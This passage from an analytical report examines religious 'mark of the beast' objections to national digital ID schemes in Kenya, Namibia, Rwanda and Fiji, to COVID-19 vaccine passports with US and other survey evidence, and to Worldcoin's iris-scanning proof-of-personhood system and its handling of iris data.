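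By the government's count, more than 36 million people, about three-quarters of the population, had registered when the drive ended in May 2019. The leaflets did not stop most Kenyans from registering, although the total does not show how many had misgivings.

The courts did much more than the preachers to delay the scheme. The day before the launch, the High Court let registration begin but barred the government from making it compulsory or denying services to people who did not register. In *Nubian Rights Forum v. Attorney General* (2020), three judges ruled that the government could continue only under comprehensive regulations. They also struck down its plans to collect DNA and the coordinates of people's homes, and recognised that people without identity documents risked exclusion. In October 2021 another judge stopped the rollout of Huduma cards because the government had not first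 assessed the risks to people's data, which a 2019 law required. These rulings concerned privacy and exclusion, not any link between the number and the Mark.

William Ruto's government, elected in 2022, dropped Huduma Namba and announced Maisha Namba, or "life number", as Biometric Update's *Kenya signs digital ID support deal with UNDP, introduces a new Namba* reported. Officials would assign each person a permanent number at birth. Julius Bitok, the senior official in charge, told religious leaders in late 2023 that the government had now done the data protection assessment and held 698 public forums, according to The Standard. He said he wanted to get it right after the "frustrations" of earlier attempts. The High Court still suspended the rollout in December 2023 and again in July 2024, though it later lifted both orders.

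The main Christian objection in 2023 came from Catholic bishops. On November 10 they declared that inserting microchips "or other digital elements" into people, especially newborn babies, would violate human dignity. They also complained of too little public consultation and worried about the security of iris data. Kenya had suspended Worldcoin, an iris-scanning project, three months earlier. On November 28 Bitok met the bishops and denied that anyone was putting chips into babies. He blamed the rumour on foreign technology firms that had failed to win the contract, according to Norbert (2023), in *KENYA*. The plan to number babies from birth may also have helped the rumour spread. The denial alone did not satisfy the bishops, who again asked for more consultation and also requested a review of the system by government and private-sector IT experts.

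Bitok had also promised that "no one will be forced to take up Maisha Card" and that existing identity cards would remain valid. But he said in the same interview that every newborn and every first-time applicant would receive the number, which they would use for school, health insurance and tax. Adults who already had a card therefore had a choice, but parents who objected to a number for their baby, as Virginia Stevens did in New York in 1976, did not.

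Other Protestant leaders gave conditional support. Bishop Philip Kitoto, chairman of the Evangelical Alliance of Kenya, called digital ID a reality the country had to embrace, but wanted an assurance that personal data would not fall into the wrong hands. Samuel Makori, a Seventh-day Adventist pastor, promised full support and asked only that the next government not start over.

### People the state would not register

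Muslim, Hindu and Sikh organisations also attended Bitok's meeting with religious leaders. The main complaint from Kenya's Muslim minorities has been discrimination in issuing identity cards, which has little to do with prophecy.

Most Kenyans get an identity card at 18 by showing a birth certificate and their parents' cards. For decades, officials also made applicants from several mostly Muslim communities appear before vetting committees, which could ask for their grandparents' documents. These communities include Kenyan Somalis and the Nubians, descendants of Sudanese soldiers whom the British army brought to Kenya. Many applicants waited years for a card, and some never got one. The Nubian Rights Forum challenged Huduma Namba in court because it feared that a digital system built on the old cards would make this exclusion permanent. People who could not get the old card would be unable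 to get the new number, and would lose access to every service that required it.

Under the same scheme, the Pentecostal leafleters did not want the number that the state was offering, while many Nubians wanted documents that it was withholding. Making a scheme voluntary protects people who refuse to register, but it does not help people whom a committee turns away. Ruto announced in February 2025 that he was ending the extra vetting in Kenya's border counties, and opponents challenged the decision in court.

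### Iris scans for voters

Kenya's electoral commission began registering voters for the 2027 election on September 29, 2025, and added an iris scan to the biometrics it collects. After the first week, the Elections Observation Group, a Kenyan monitoring body, asked the commission to explain how it would use and store the scans, according to Musau (2025), in *ELOG wants IEBC to clarify use, storage of iris scan data*. The Catholic bishops had asked the same data protection question about Maisha Namba.

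The registration figures do not show whether the scans deterred people from registering. The commission registered 7,048 new voters in the first four days, or about 1,760 a day (Kimani, 2025, *Over 7,000 new voters registered as IEBC rolls out iris scan technology*). By August 2026 the total had reached 2.94 million (Kihaki, *IEBC steps up 2027 election preparations as voter registration hits 2.94 million*), an average of roughly 9,000 a day, five times the initial rate.

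The commission projects a register of about 28.5 million voters, up from 22.1 million in 2022. New registrations cover less than half of that increase. Apathy and distrust of elections could explain the shortfall as easily as fear of the scanner. To isolate the scanner's effect, the commission would need to compare similar places that registered voters with and without it.

### Namibia: "the same as a bank card"

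Officials can respond to religious fears about an identity system by correcting mistakes about the technology, disputing the interpretation of scripture, or changing the system. Kenya's government tried all three. In 2026, Namibia relied mainly on correcting technical mistakes, Rwanda on disputing the interpretation of scripture, and Fiji on a concession about whether the ID would be compulsory.

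In June 2026, people in Namibia's Omusati region protested and petitioned against a planned electronic identity card, which they believed the government would use to microchip and track them. Lucia Iipumbu, the home affairs minister, dismissed the claims in the National Assembly (Fillemon, 2026, *Minister Iipumbu dismisses Namibia e-ID 'microchip tracking' allegations*). In July, the government responded to fears about the mark of the beast by saying that the card's microchip was the same technology as in bank cards and electronic passports (Josef, 2026, *Govt dismisses 'mark of the beast' conspiracies over e-IDs*). Etienne Maritz, the ministry's executive director, had made the same comparison a year earlier simply to describe the card (allAfrica, *Namibia*).

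The ministry's director of civil registration told NBC Namibia that the chip sits inside the card, under the coat of arms, and holds the details printed on the card plus two thumbprints. At a bank, one device reads the chip and the customer puts a thumb on another. If the prints match, the bank knows that the card belongs to the person presenting it. Officials stressed that nobody would have a chip implanted.

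This is a good answer to the fear of implants. It also partly answers the fear of tracking, because a contactless chip of this kind works only within a few centimetres of a reader and cannot transmit its owner's location. But an official could still follow someone's movements through the records banks and offices keep when they read the card.

A bank card is an unfortunate comparison for somebody worried about buying and selling, since many people already use one for both. The director's own example was a customer who gives a thumbprint to use a bank. Liberty Buchanan in New York likewise objected only to the finger scan, not to collecting her benefits by machine.

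The comparison also covers only the card. Stefanus van Staden, an official in the prime minister's office, explained that the card would lead to a "digital identity" held in an authentication gateway, which would become "a single point of access to all other services". A bank card does not provide that kind of access. Mutungi and others who hold the precursor reading would worry more about the gateway than about the chip. NBC Namibia reported that Job Amupanda, an opposition MP, supported the project but told Parliament that, alongside the conspiracy theories, there was the "objective reality" that Namibia lacked secure digital infrastructure.

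From July 27, ministry teams held public meetings in Namibia's eastern Omaheke region, with support from the United Nations Development Programme. People asked about privacy, security, fees and how to replace a damaged card, according to Biometric Update's *Namibia steps up public outreach ahead of digital ID rollout*.

Several residents said the meetings had changed their minds. Stephanus Katjivive, from the village of Ehungiro, was surprised by how much the ministry's account differed from "the information on the street". He said "there is no more fear" and planned to be among the first to get the card. Fredericks Langman, a chief of the San people, said officials had cleared up the doubts he raised with them. These accounts come from the state-owned newspaper New Era, in an article allAfrica republished as *Namibia* (2026).

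This is weak evidence that the explanation works. Everyone quoted had chosen to attend and supported the card afterwards, and none of them mentioned the Mark. Elephant Kahuure, an elderly resident, complained that most young people had stayed away, and people who already distrusted the ministry may also have stayed away. Enrolment figures can't yet be used to test the explanation. The government planned to start issuing cards in September but was still preparing to launch the delayed scheme on October 8, according to *Namibia MPs press government on security, access and reach* (Macdonald, 2026).

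### Rwanda: a pastor's answer and an arrest

Rwanda's Single Digital ID collects fingerprints, iris scans and a facial photograph. Joseph Twahirwa, a 48-year-old from Kayonza District in the east, told The New Times that these scans looked like biblical events "unfolding before our eyes". He had heard for decades that people without a digital ID would lose access to services, and he was still not fully convinced that the ID was "just technology".

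The newspaper published a reply from Christine Katiyi Banda, a pastor at New Life Church in Kigali, who said there was "no link whatsoever" between the ID and prophecy and urged readers to register. She gave the preterist explanation and added that the Bible does not mention modern identity systems.

This answers someone who thinks Revelation names the digital ID, but it is unlikely to persuade a futurist. Banda accepted that other Christians believe the visions may concern future events, but gave them no reason to rule out the ID as one of those events. The historical explanation also offers some support for Twahirwa's practical worry, because Banda said the Romans sometimes excluded Christians from economic life for refusing allegiance to the emperor. Rwanda plans to phase out its old plastic identity cards by June 2027, according to ID4Africa's *Rwanda's Single Digital Identity* (2026),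 a set of conference slides. People without the new ID could then have trouble getting services, whether or not it is connected to the Mark.

Banda has one clear advantage over Kibicho and other officials who interpret scripture, because congregations expect pastors to do it. Experiments on religious messengers have tested whether this expectation makes people more likely to listen.

The authorities also arrested a man in Ruhango District for "misleading others" by telling them that the digital ID was part of biblical prophecy, according to a senior registration official who spoke anonymously. They later "educated" him and gave him time to understand the process. The official had often come across similar beliefs in religious circles, including in Kigali and the east. Arresting people does not address these beliefs and may confirm believers' suspicions about the scheme. It also gives others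 a reason to keep their objections to themselves, which makes the beliefs harder to count.

Registration in Rwanda has grown quickly. More than 300,000 people had registered by November 20, 2025, according to The New Times' *Rwanda* (2025). Some months later, almost 1.5 million had finished every stage of registration and another 1.69 million, many of them children, had yet to give their biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *Rwanda digital ID initiative advances with 1.5 million enrollments*. By about June 2026 the total was above 4.4 million, in a country of about 14 million.

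Numbers were already rising fast as the government extended registration from one province to the next, and people knew that their old cards would expire, so it would be a mistake to credit this growth to Banda or the awareness campaigns. The 4.4 million may also include people who have not yet had the scan, which Twahirwa found the most troubling step.

### Fiji: "the only reassurance I can give"

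Fiji's central bank is leading the design of a national ID together with the policing and communications ministry. It held public consultations in March and April 2026. At a session in Suva, the capital, church leaders cited 666 and warned of a single system of control that would take away personal choice. Fiji Sun's *Concerns over 'end times' arise at proposed National ID consultation* (2026) reported that these fears dominated the discussion. Yet Warua (2026), in *Privacy concerns take centre stage at National ID consultations*, reported that data privacy and trust dominated a consultation on March 30. The two reports may describe different sessions, but a single news story is still a poor measure of how common a religious objection is.

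Esala Masitabua, the bank's deputy governor, answered most of the questions. In Lautoka he said that he could not see the link with Revelation 13. Fiji Sun's *National ID system not ‘mark of the beast’: RBF* (2026) quotes him as saying, "God made us all different. No fingerprints are the same". He said the system would use this God-given uniqueness to improve services. Metropolitan Nektarios in Greece also held that God makes each person unique, but he concluded that the state should not reduce people to numbers. Masitabua's argument may persuade someone who thinks fingerprinting is unnatural, but it does not address who would control the system.

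Sekove Bainivanua, who leads an association of former servicemen, defended the ID at the same meeting by arguing that prophecy was coming true. He said Christians who opposed it did not understand the Bible, because "it will come to pass" whether they agreed or not. A person can therefore believe that a technology fulfils Revelation and still support it.

In Suva, Masitabua conceded, "The only reassurance I can give is that it's voluntary." He added that excluding people from buying and selling was "not the policy intention", and said the bank was working to keep the ID voluntary "even in the years to come", according to FBC News' *Faith fears surface over proposed National ID program* (2026). These assurances address the fear of compulsion without asking anyone to give up a belief, but they cannot rule out a change of policy. Masitabua acknowledged that Parliament could amend the law through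 the full legislative process. Tom Gilbreath made the same point against Britain's digital ID.

A voluntary ID can also become hard to avoid. When Saliceni Raiwalui, who runs the town council in Nadi, asked what would happen to people who did not register, Masitabua replied that they would "continue to face the current frustration". More than 4,000 applications for school assistance were stuck because officials could not verify the applicants, according to Fiji Sun's *Fijians who opt out of digital ID may face service delays* (2026). Masitabua expected people to accept the ID as they had accepted M-PAiSA, a mobile payment service that many doubted when it launched in 2010 but that "everybody" now used. He meant the comparison as encouragement, but it could sound like a warning to somebody who fears a payment system that nobody can live without.

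Raiwalui wanted registration to be compulsory so that nobody would be turned away for not being in the system. Masitabua answered that compulsion would heighten people's concerns, including religious ones. Fiji Government and Reserve Bank of Fiji's *Fiji National Identity Programme* (2026) had already proposed a voluntary ID on March 24, three days before the consultations began, so objections raised there cannot have been the original reason for making it voluntary.

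The consultations may have influenced later changes. The March paper promised people access to their data, corrections and a way to complain. The draft law that ministers endorsed on November 20 adds a right to withdraw from the system and protects people from losing benefits or services solely because they have no national ID (Rabonu, 2026, *National ID registration to remain voluntary*). It also requires the holder's consent for every identity check. Masitabua had said that the concerns of faith groups and civil society would shape the law (FBC News, 2026, *RBF assures, proposed National ID will not be forced on Fijians*), but these safeguards would appeal equally to people worried about privacy, so it is hard to tell whose complaints influenced the draft.

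The draft includes special arrangements for people who cannot give certain biometrics because of age, disability or illness. Rabonu mentions none for people who refuse on religious grounds. Consol made a similar distinction when it gave injured miners a keypad but told Beverly Butcher to use the scanner. The consequences would be milder in Fiji, because an objector could keep using existing documents. But a believer who would accept the ID and objects only to an eye scan might have to go without the ID.

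The government planned to introduce the bill in the parliamentary sitting from November 30 to December 4. No one yet knows whether the promise of a voluntary system will make religious Fijians more willing to register. Comparing Fiji's registration rate with Rwanda's would not settle this, because the two countries differ in much more than how officials answered questions about the Mark. A better test would randomly assign different answers to similar groups of people and compare their registration rates.

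## COVID-19 vaccines and vaccine passports

In 2021 several governments required people to show vaccine passports, which certified vaccination, recovery or testing, to enter places, travel or work. These rules deliberately came close to deciding who may buy and sell, which Fiji's officials could promise a future ID was not meant to do. On August 3 Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York City, ordered restaurants, bars and gyms to admit only customers with proof of vaccination. He warned unvaccinated people of "more and more things you can't do".

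### Why the certificate fitted the passage better

A COVID-19 vaccine alone matched Revelation 13 poorly, since it involved no number and did not stop anyone from buying or selling. A vaccine passport was on paper or a phone rather than on the body, but it could make everyday activities conditional on proof of vaccination, much as Revelation makes buying and selling conditional on having the Mark of the Beast.

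An order in the Philippines came closest to the biblical text. Junard Chan, mayor of Lapu-Lapu, a city of about 500,000 people, announced that from August 25, 2021, only people with vaccination cards could enter markets, supermarkets, grocery stores and convenience stores. D'Hippolito (2021), in *Vaccine Passports*, quoted the order as a sign of what the Antichrist would demand.

Other schemes gave unvaccinated people an alternative. In November 2020 Eyal Zimlichman, a senior Israeli hospital doctor, described to the Israeli parliament a "Green Status" that would admit vaccinated people to shopping malls, hotels and restaurants. Everybody else could enter after a PCR test. Zimlichman expected people to get vaccinated "without our obligating them". Tom Gilbreath's complaint about Britain's supposedly voluntary digital ID would apply here too, although a health official could see the scheme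 as respecting people's choices.

### The vaccine, the certificate and what might follow

Some people believed the COVID-19 vaccine itself was the Mark, as campaigners in Mizoram had feared the measles-rubella vaccine was. The South China Morning Post's *Why some Americans resist Covid-19 vaccines, 'mark of the beast'* reports that Peter Feaman, a Republican Party official in Florida, called the vaccines "the mark of the beast" and compared them to a false god. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, called proposed vaccine passports "Biden's Mark of the Beast".

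D'Hippolito denied that proof of vaccination was the Mark of the Beast "in and of itself" but called it a prototype that governments and businesses could use to force obedience. He also doubted that the vaccines worked, and cited a Jerusalem hospital where 85 to 90 per cent of new patients had received them. That figure is weak evidence, because most older Israelis, who were the most likely to need hospital care, were vaccinated. His argument shows how a reading of Revelation and a distrust of medicine can support each other.

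These beliefs give people reasons to refuse different things. Someone who thinks the vaccine is the Mark will refuse it even where no rule requires it, but could accept a certificate based on a negative test. Someone who objects only to the certificate could get vaccinated and then decline to show proof. That person would count as willing in surveys that cover only vaccination. Someone who holds the precursor reading might accept both and still oppose the policy.

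Christian writers who rejected the first two claims often acknowledged a resemblance. The Line of Fire's *The COVID Vaccine is Not the 'Mark of the Beast'* lists the threatened loss of services as a parallel with Revelation 13:17, but answers "Absolutely not" to whether the vaccine is the Mark. Greg Laurie, an American pastor who had been vaccinated, argued that the Mark is a pledge of loyalty to the Antichrist and that God would not condemn people for taking something unwittingly. The Russian church's Synod had said much the same about taxpayer numbers.

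C.D. Cunningham, a supporter of vaccination, argued in Public Square Magazine's *The Mark of the Beast is More Than a Punchline* that journalists should have explained how vaccine passports differed from the mark of the beast instead of mocking Greene. The mark in Revelation is demanded worldwide by a leader whom people must worship or die, while vaccine passports were local or national and involved no worship. But Cunningham wrongly wrote that all vaccine passports carried a UPC barcode, the kind found on groceries, which could have spread the fear he wanted to calm. Many used QR codes, which lack the guard bars that some people mistake for sixes.

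In Britain, clergy opposed vaccine certificates mainly for reasons other than the Mark of the Beast. More than 1,200 church leaders signed an open letter to Prime Minister Boris Johnson in April 2021. They argued that a vaccine passport would coerce people into a medical decision and could lead to a surveillance state, and said they would not close their churches to people without a vaccine passport. The arguments about coercion and surveillance were not specifically religious. The government could have met the concern about church access by exempting places of worship, but an exemption would not have helped a believer who thought the certificate was the Mark.

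### Who accepted vaccination

The Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI) and Interfaith Youth Core (IFYC), two American non-profits, surveyed US adults about religion and vaccination three times in 2021. They counted respondents as accepting vaccination if they had received a dose or would get one as soon as possible. The table shows the March results, from PRRI's *Religious Identities and the Race Against the Virus* (2021), and the June results, from PRRI's second report.

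| Group | Accepting, March 2021 | Accepting, June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 58% | 71% |
| Jewish | 85% | 85% |
| Hispanic Catholic | 56% | 80% |
| White Catholic | 68% | 79% |
| Religiously unaffiliated | 60% | 75% |
| White mainline Protestant | 63% | 74% |
| Black Protestant | 49% | 66% |
| Latter-day Saint | 50% | 65% |
| White evangelical Protestant | 45% | 56% |
| Hispanic Protestant | 43% | 56% |

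White evangelicals were the most likely to refuse outright, at 26 per cent in March and 24 per cent in June. Hispanic Protestants were more often undecided, but by November 77 per cent of them accepted vaccination, the same as the national figure. Doctrine does not easily explain such a rapid change. In June, 44 per cent of those still unvaccinated said one of their reasons was a lack of time for the appointment or for possible side effects.

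In the third survey, conducted with 5,721 people from October 18 to November 9, PRRI asked about religious objections in two ways. Half the respondents were asked whether vaccination "goes against my religious beliefs", and 13 per cent agreed. The other half were asked whether "the teachings of my religion" prohibited it, and 10 per cent agreed. The gap was much larger among people who refused vaccination, at 52 per cent against 33 per cent. Many refusers therefore saw their objection as religious without attributing it to their church, much as Beverly Butcher had with the hand scanner.

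### How many people thought it was the Mark?

The PRRI–IFYC questions do not show how many of these objections concerned Revelation. A respondent might instead have objected to the use of cell lines from aborted foetuses in developing the vaccines, or thought that a Christian should rely on God for protection. But anyone who sincerely believed the vaccine was the Mark would presumably have said that it went against their religious beliefs, so the 13 per cent is a rough upper limit for that belief among American adults in late 2021. The figure does not measure how many objected to the certificate or saw it as a precursor to the Mark.

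In an online survey of Ghanaian parents, reported in *Parents’ and guardians’ acceptability of COVID-19 vaccination for children in Ghana*, 76.1 per cent disagreed with a statement likening the vaccine to the mark of the beast. The other 23.9 per cent agreed or were neutral. Of those who disagreed, 80.1 per cent would accept vaccination for their children, compared with 53.4 per cent of the neutral group and 46.2 per cent of those who agreed.

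Nearly half the parents who agreed with the comparison would have let their children have the vaccine. Some may have seen only a resemblance, because the statement said "likened unto" the Mark. Vaccine acceptance was 34 percentage points lower among parents who agreed with the comparison than among those who rejected it. But acceptance was also 26 points lower among parents who thought natural immunity was better than vaccination than among those who disagreed, so the Mark was far from the only belief associated with reluctance. Online samples tend to miss people who are poorer or less connected.

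No good national figure appears to exist for the share of people who believed that the vaccine or the certificate was the Mark. Surveys more often asked about related beliefs. In *Vaccine Refusal in the Czech Republic Is Associated with Being Spiritual* (2021), Kosarkova, Malinakova and colleagues asked 459 Czech believers whether they agreed with six religious claims about the pandemic, including that vaccination was "a sign of the end of the world". About a quarter believed at least one claim. Church members were no more likely to do so than other believers, but people who reported frequent spiritual experiences and belonged to no church were much more likely to. Only 35 respondents were in this group, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

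### Religion, party and distrust

*Religious Reactions to Vaccination in the US* (Djupe, Adkins and Neiheisel, 2021) reports a survey of 3,600 American adults in spring 2021. The survey measured belief in active evil with three statements, one of which was that the devil exists. Stronger belief went with more vaccine refusal among Republicans and independents but not among Democrats. Belief in active evil apparently led people to refuse the vaccine only in a political setting where the vaccine looked like part of that evil.

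Vaccine acceptance also varied among Republicans. In June 2021, 55 per cent of white evangelical Republicans accepted vaccination, compared with 67 per cent of other Republicans. The gap by news source was much wider. Among Republicans who most trusted mainstream television news, 77 per cent accepted vaccination, compared with 45 per cent of those who most trusted far-right channels. This comparison does not separate the effect of the channels from the views that led people to choose them.

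Going to church is sometimes linked with higher vaccination rates. Djupe and colleagues found that vaccine refusal generally fell as attendance rose, except among evangelical and non-denominational Protestants. *Spillover of Vaccine Hesitancy into Adult COVID-19 and Influenza* reports that Americans with no religious affiliation were significantly more likely to be unvaccinated, after adjusting for politics, education and other characteristics.

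Christian nationalism, the idea that American government and Christianity belong together, predicted vaccine refusal better than churchgoing did. In May 2021 the sociologists Katie Corcoran, Christopher Scheitle and Bernard DiGregorio asked 2,000 US adults how far they agreed that the federal government "should declare the United States a Christian nation". They wrote in The Conversation's *Religion shapes vaccine views* that respondents were 17 per cent less likely to have received or plan to receive a COVID-19 vaccine for each one-point rise in agreement on a five-point scale. In WVU Today's *Christian nationalism, vaccine hesitancy and science skeptics* (2021), Scheitle cautioned against treating all evangelicals as Christian nationalists, who he estimated make up about a fifth of the population.

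The question measures a political attitude as well as a religious one, and people can agree with it without holding any view about the end of the world. Djupe and colleagues found that vaccine refusal was closely linked to expecting Democrats to persecute Christians, while people with more national pride were more willing to get vaccinated. That expectation of persecution is compatible with a futurist reading of Revelation, but people can also get it from partisan news.

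Vaccine distrust among biblical literalists fits better with the idea that fear of the Mark drove refusal. The Baylor Religion Survey's *Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2023), based on interviews with 1,248 Americans in 2021, found that 20 per cent of literalists agreed that a COVID-19 vaccine "should not be trusted", against 13 per cent of all respondents. That comparison does not control for party or education. Corcoran and her colleagues controlled for other characteristics and found that literalists scored 18 per cent higher on scepticism about vaccines in general than people who saw no divine source in the Bible. For COVID-19 vaccines, however, being Protestant mattered most. This fits poorly with the idea that fear of the Mark drove refusal, because that fear was specifically about the COVID-19 vaccines and should have made literalism more important for them.

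They also found a religious reason for refusal unrelated to the Mark of the Beast. People with the strongest belief in a God who intervenes in the world had a 73 per cent predicted chance of being vaccinated or intending to be, compared with 88 per cent for those with the weakest belief. A person who expects God to prevent illness may see no need for a vaccine, even if they don't think it endangers the soul.

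Bacon, An and colleagues (2023), in *Novel Psychosocial Correlates of COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy*, compared end-times belief with distrust of medicine. In June 2021 they surveyed about 1,400 US adults, using a scale of religious beliefs that included the statement that the pandemic was "a sign that the rapture is coming". After adjusting for party, evangelical identity, education, income, age, gender and race, they found that firm refusers differed from vaccinated people by 0.26 standard deviations on religious beliefs, 0.83 on distrust of the health care system and 0.93 on belief in misinformation about the vaccines.

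If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.26 means that a randomly chosen refuser would have stronger Rapture beliefs than a randomly chosen vaccinated person about 57 per cent of the time. For distrust of health care, the figure would be about 72 per cent. End-times belief was therefore a poor way to tell the two groups apart. It also did not clearly separate firm refusers from unvaccinated people who might still change their minds. The researchers discarded more than half the responses, mostly because people had rushed through the survey.

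A later study found a similar ranking. *Religious beliefs and practices, political orientation, and distrust in healthcare predict attitudes* (Solomon, Chin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2023 survey of 4,939 US adults about mRNA vaccines, the type most Americans received against COVID-19. Its measure of concern included worry that "people will be required to get mRNA vaccines", so it partly captured opposition to compulsion. Among respondents who were neither atheist nor agnostic, distrust of health care predicted concern most strongly, followed by conservative politics. Fundamentalist belief and the belief that God is present in the body were more weakly linked to concern, but these links remained after controlling for other factors.

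Distrust, politics and knowledge of genetics together explained 28 per cent of the variation in concern, and adding religious beliefs raised that to 34 per cent. This probably understates religion's part, because the researchers entered the religious variables last and so attributed any overlap between religion and distrust to distrust. They would count someone's distrust of hospitals as secular even if it came from learning in church that worldly institutions serve the Antichrist.

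None of these analyses tested trust in government as a rival explanation, and Bacon and colleagues list it among the factors they did not measure. This gap is serious because governments require the certificates, and interviews suggest that religious objection and distrust of government can be hard to separate. In *Lay beliefs of COVID-19 vaccine refusal among intercity commercial drivers*, three drivers in Ghana's Volta region called the vaccine the mark of the Antichrist. One, aged 44, said corrupt officials were already condemned and wanted Christians to join them in hell, and asked whether those officials had shared their money with him while they were enjoying it.

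### What clergy could change

Many religious leaders endorsed vaccination. Pope Francis presented it as a moral obligation, and the US Catholic bishops judged the vaccines "morally permissible" but asked Catholics to protest against the use of foetal cell lines. The evangelist Franklin Graham cited the parable of the Good Samaritan in support. But congregants did not always agree. Baptist News Global reported a national survey in which 95 per cent of evangelical pastors intended to get the vaccine, compared with 50 per cent of their congregants.

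The PRRI–IFYC survey of March 2021 covered six faith-based approaches to encouraging vaccination: a religious leader recommending the vaccine, a religious leader getting vaccinated, a congregation holding an information forum, a congregation hosting a clinic, a congregation helping with appointments, and learning that a fellow member had been vaccinated. Of people who were hesitant, 26 per cent said at least one of these would make them more likely to get vaccinated, as did 47 per cent of hesitant white evangelicals who attended services. A larger share of all hesitant people, 40 per cent, said that seeing a friend or relative get vaccinated would help, and the same share said so of a doctor.

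Far fewer outright refusers responded to the faith-based approaches. PRRI's report puts the March figure at 6 per cent in one part and 8 per cent in another. The figure was 12 per cent in June, when the survey tested four more approaches. In June, 32 per cent of vaccinated people who attended services said that at least one approach had made them more likely to get the vaccine. People are not always good at predicting or explaining their own decisions, so these answers are weaker evidence than the experiments on religious messengers. Hosting a clinic or booking an appointment also helps people who have no religious objection.

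### Did certificates raise uptake or harden refusal?

A certificate rule can most easily persuade people who are waiting for a reason to act. In the PRRI–IFYC survey, 9 per cent of Americans said in March 2021 that they would get vaccinated only if work, school or another activity required it, and 5 per cent said so in June. Chan said that average daily vaccinations in Lapu-Lapu rose from 2,000 to 5,600 after his order, but he was defending his own policy, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as new vaccine supplies.

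In a 2022 study in The Lancet Public Health, Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer used a stronger method, comparing each of six countries that required certificates with a mix of countries that did not, weighted to match its earlier vaccination trend. Vaccinations rose above the expected level in France, Italy, Israel and Switzerland, starting about 20 days before the rules took effect and lasting up to 40 days afterwards. They found no clear increase in Germany or Denmark. The results cover whole populations, so they do not show whether any religious objectors accepted vaccination.

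The share of Americans who refused vaccination outright hardly changed, from 14 per cent in March 2021 to 13 per cent in both June and November. New York's rule and many employers' requirements came between the last two surveys, so they did not cause a visible national rise in refusal. Some hesitant people may still have begun refusing while an equal number of refusers stopped. Among white evangelicals who attended services, refusal was 26 per cent in March and 30 per cent in November, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

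Resentment of the rules was common. In the November survey, 71 per cent of unvaccinated Americans were angry at people who thought they had the right to tell them to get vaccinated. Bacon and colleagues found that firm refusers scored higher on a general tendency to resist restrictions, though by only 0.33 standard deviations. For people who expect the authorities to force the Mark on everyone, a mandate confirms the prophecy. One of the Ghanaian drivers, aged 35, gave that expectation as his reason for saying he would never get vaccinated, even if it became compulsory.

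In November, 31 per cent of unvaccinated Americans had asked for a religious exemption or planned to. Among all adults, 59 per cent thought too many people were using religion as an excuse to avoid vaccination. Just over half would have granted an exemption to someone with a document from a religious leader, but only 39 per cent would have granted one to anyone who said vaccination went against their beliefs.

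## Worldcoin and its iris scans

Unlike vaccine passports, which penalised people who refused, Worldcoin offered some of its cryptocurrency to anyone who let its camera scan their eyes. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, conceived the private project with Alex Blania and Max Novendstern, and it launched in July 2023 after trials in about two dozen countries. It is now called World, and the company Tools for Humanity develops its technology. Its credential, World ID, is a form of proof of personhood, a way to show that an account belongs to a distinct living human.

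Nick Pickles, the company's chief policy officer, explained why people might need such a system in *Can This Orb Kill AI Bots?* (2026), an interview with Jon Bateman. He argued that AI can now solve the picture puzzles websites use to keep bots out, and that fake accounts cost almost nothing to create. Bots could therefore swamp ticket sales, polls and driving test bookings until nobody could use them online. Pickles also defended anonymity, arguing that a website that has to keep out children needs only confirmation that a visitor is over 18, not a date of birth.

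### From an eye to a credential

A new user downloads World's app and shows a QR code to the Orb, a white sphere with a camera in it. The New American's *AI Creator Releases Eye Scanner to Distinguish Man From Machine* quotes a Time reporter's description of the next few seconds. An infrared camera and a thermometer confirmed that the reporter was a living person, while a telephoto lens zoomed in on the iris. Software then turned the image into an iris code, a string of 12,800 binary digits. The Orb also photographs the user's face, according to Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2025).

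World then has to compare the new code with the code of everyone who enrolled earlier. With 18 million people enrolled, the error rate per comparison must be about one in 1.8 billion to keep a newcomer's risk of a false match to 1 per cent, according to the formula given earlier. If World enrolled all eight billion people on earth, the rate would have to be about one in 800 billion.

The Worldcoin Foundation originally kept iris codes in a central database. TACEO, a firm that writes about the cryptography involved, cites Matthew Green's warning that a large collection of real iris codes could be valuable, and therefore risky, even with no names attached. World has since started splitting each code into "secret shares". According to its privacy page, a share looks random on its own, and independent computers compare the shares without reassembling any code. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity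 Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes the company as saying that three outside organisations do this work.

A simplified version shows how such a comparison is possible. Suppose one digit of a code is 1. The system gives random digits to two of the servers, say 0 and 1, and gives the third whichever digit makes the total odd, here 0. If the code digit were 0, the total would have to be even. Even two servers together cannot work out the code digit from their shares. To compare two people's codes, each server adds its share of one person's digit to its share of the other's. The combined total is odd where the codes differ and even where they agree, and the servers can jointly count the differences without revealing where they are. Two scans of the same eye differ in relatively few digits, while scans of different eyes differ in about half. World's real system is more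 elaborate, but it also depends on the organisations not pooling their shares, because together they could rebuild the codes.

If there is no match, the user receives a World ID without giving a name, email address or phone number. When the user presents the ID, their phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the holder is one of the verified people without showing which one. According to the project's older white paper, in a copy kept by WorldDAO, nobody can recover the iris code from such a proof or tell that proofs given to two different applications came from the same person. Blania told a conference in 2025 that users are "fully anonymous to the platform" and stay anonymous between platforms, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

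World ID is quite different from Greece's Personal Number on this point. Metropolitan Nektarios feared that the Personal Number would be a single key to all of a citizen's records, whereas services that receive only these proofs have no shared number with which to match their files. But Greeks can get a Personal Number without an eye scan. Somebody like Liberty Buchanan, who accepted photographs and payment cards but refused finger imaging, would probably find World ID worse than the Greek system.

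### What remains after deletion

According to Tools for Humanity's policy, the Orb keeps the photographs and iris code only for the seconds needed to verify someone. It encrypts them, sends them to the user's phone and deletes its own copy. The company concludes that "you alone have a copy of your personal data". People could previously choose to let the project keep their data, but Worldcoin's *Understanding Personal Custody and its benefits* (2024) announced the end of that option.

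On its website, Tools for Humanity describes the shares of the iris code as protected fragments of the codes of everyone an Orb has verified. The Time reporter learned only weeks after being scanned that a deletion request removes the code from the user's phone but not these shares, and that an Orb would still recognise a returning user from them. The reporter called the company's privacy claims "a sleight of hand".

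Both sides largely agree about what remains but disagree about whether it is personal data. The company argues that it has "effectively anonymized" the code because no share can be traced to anyone on its own. Ashkan Soltani, a former head of California's privacy agency, objected that identifiers derived from a person's body are permanently linked to that person. His objection is stronger for the system as a whole, because a system that can recognise a returning person still holds information particular to that person, even if the information is split into shares.

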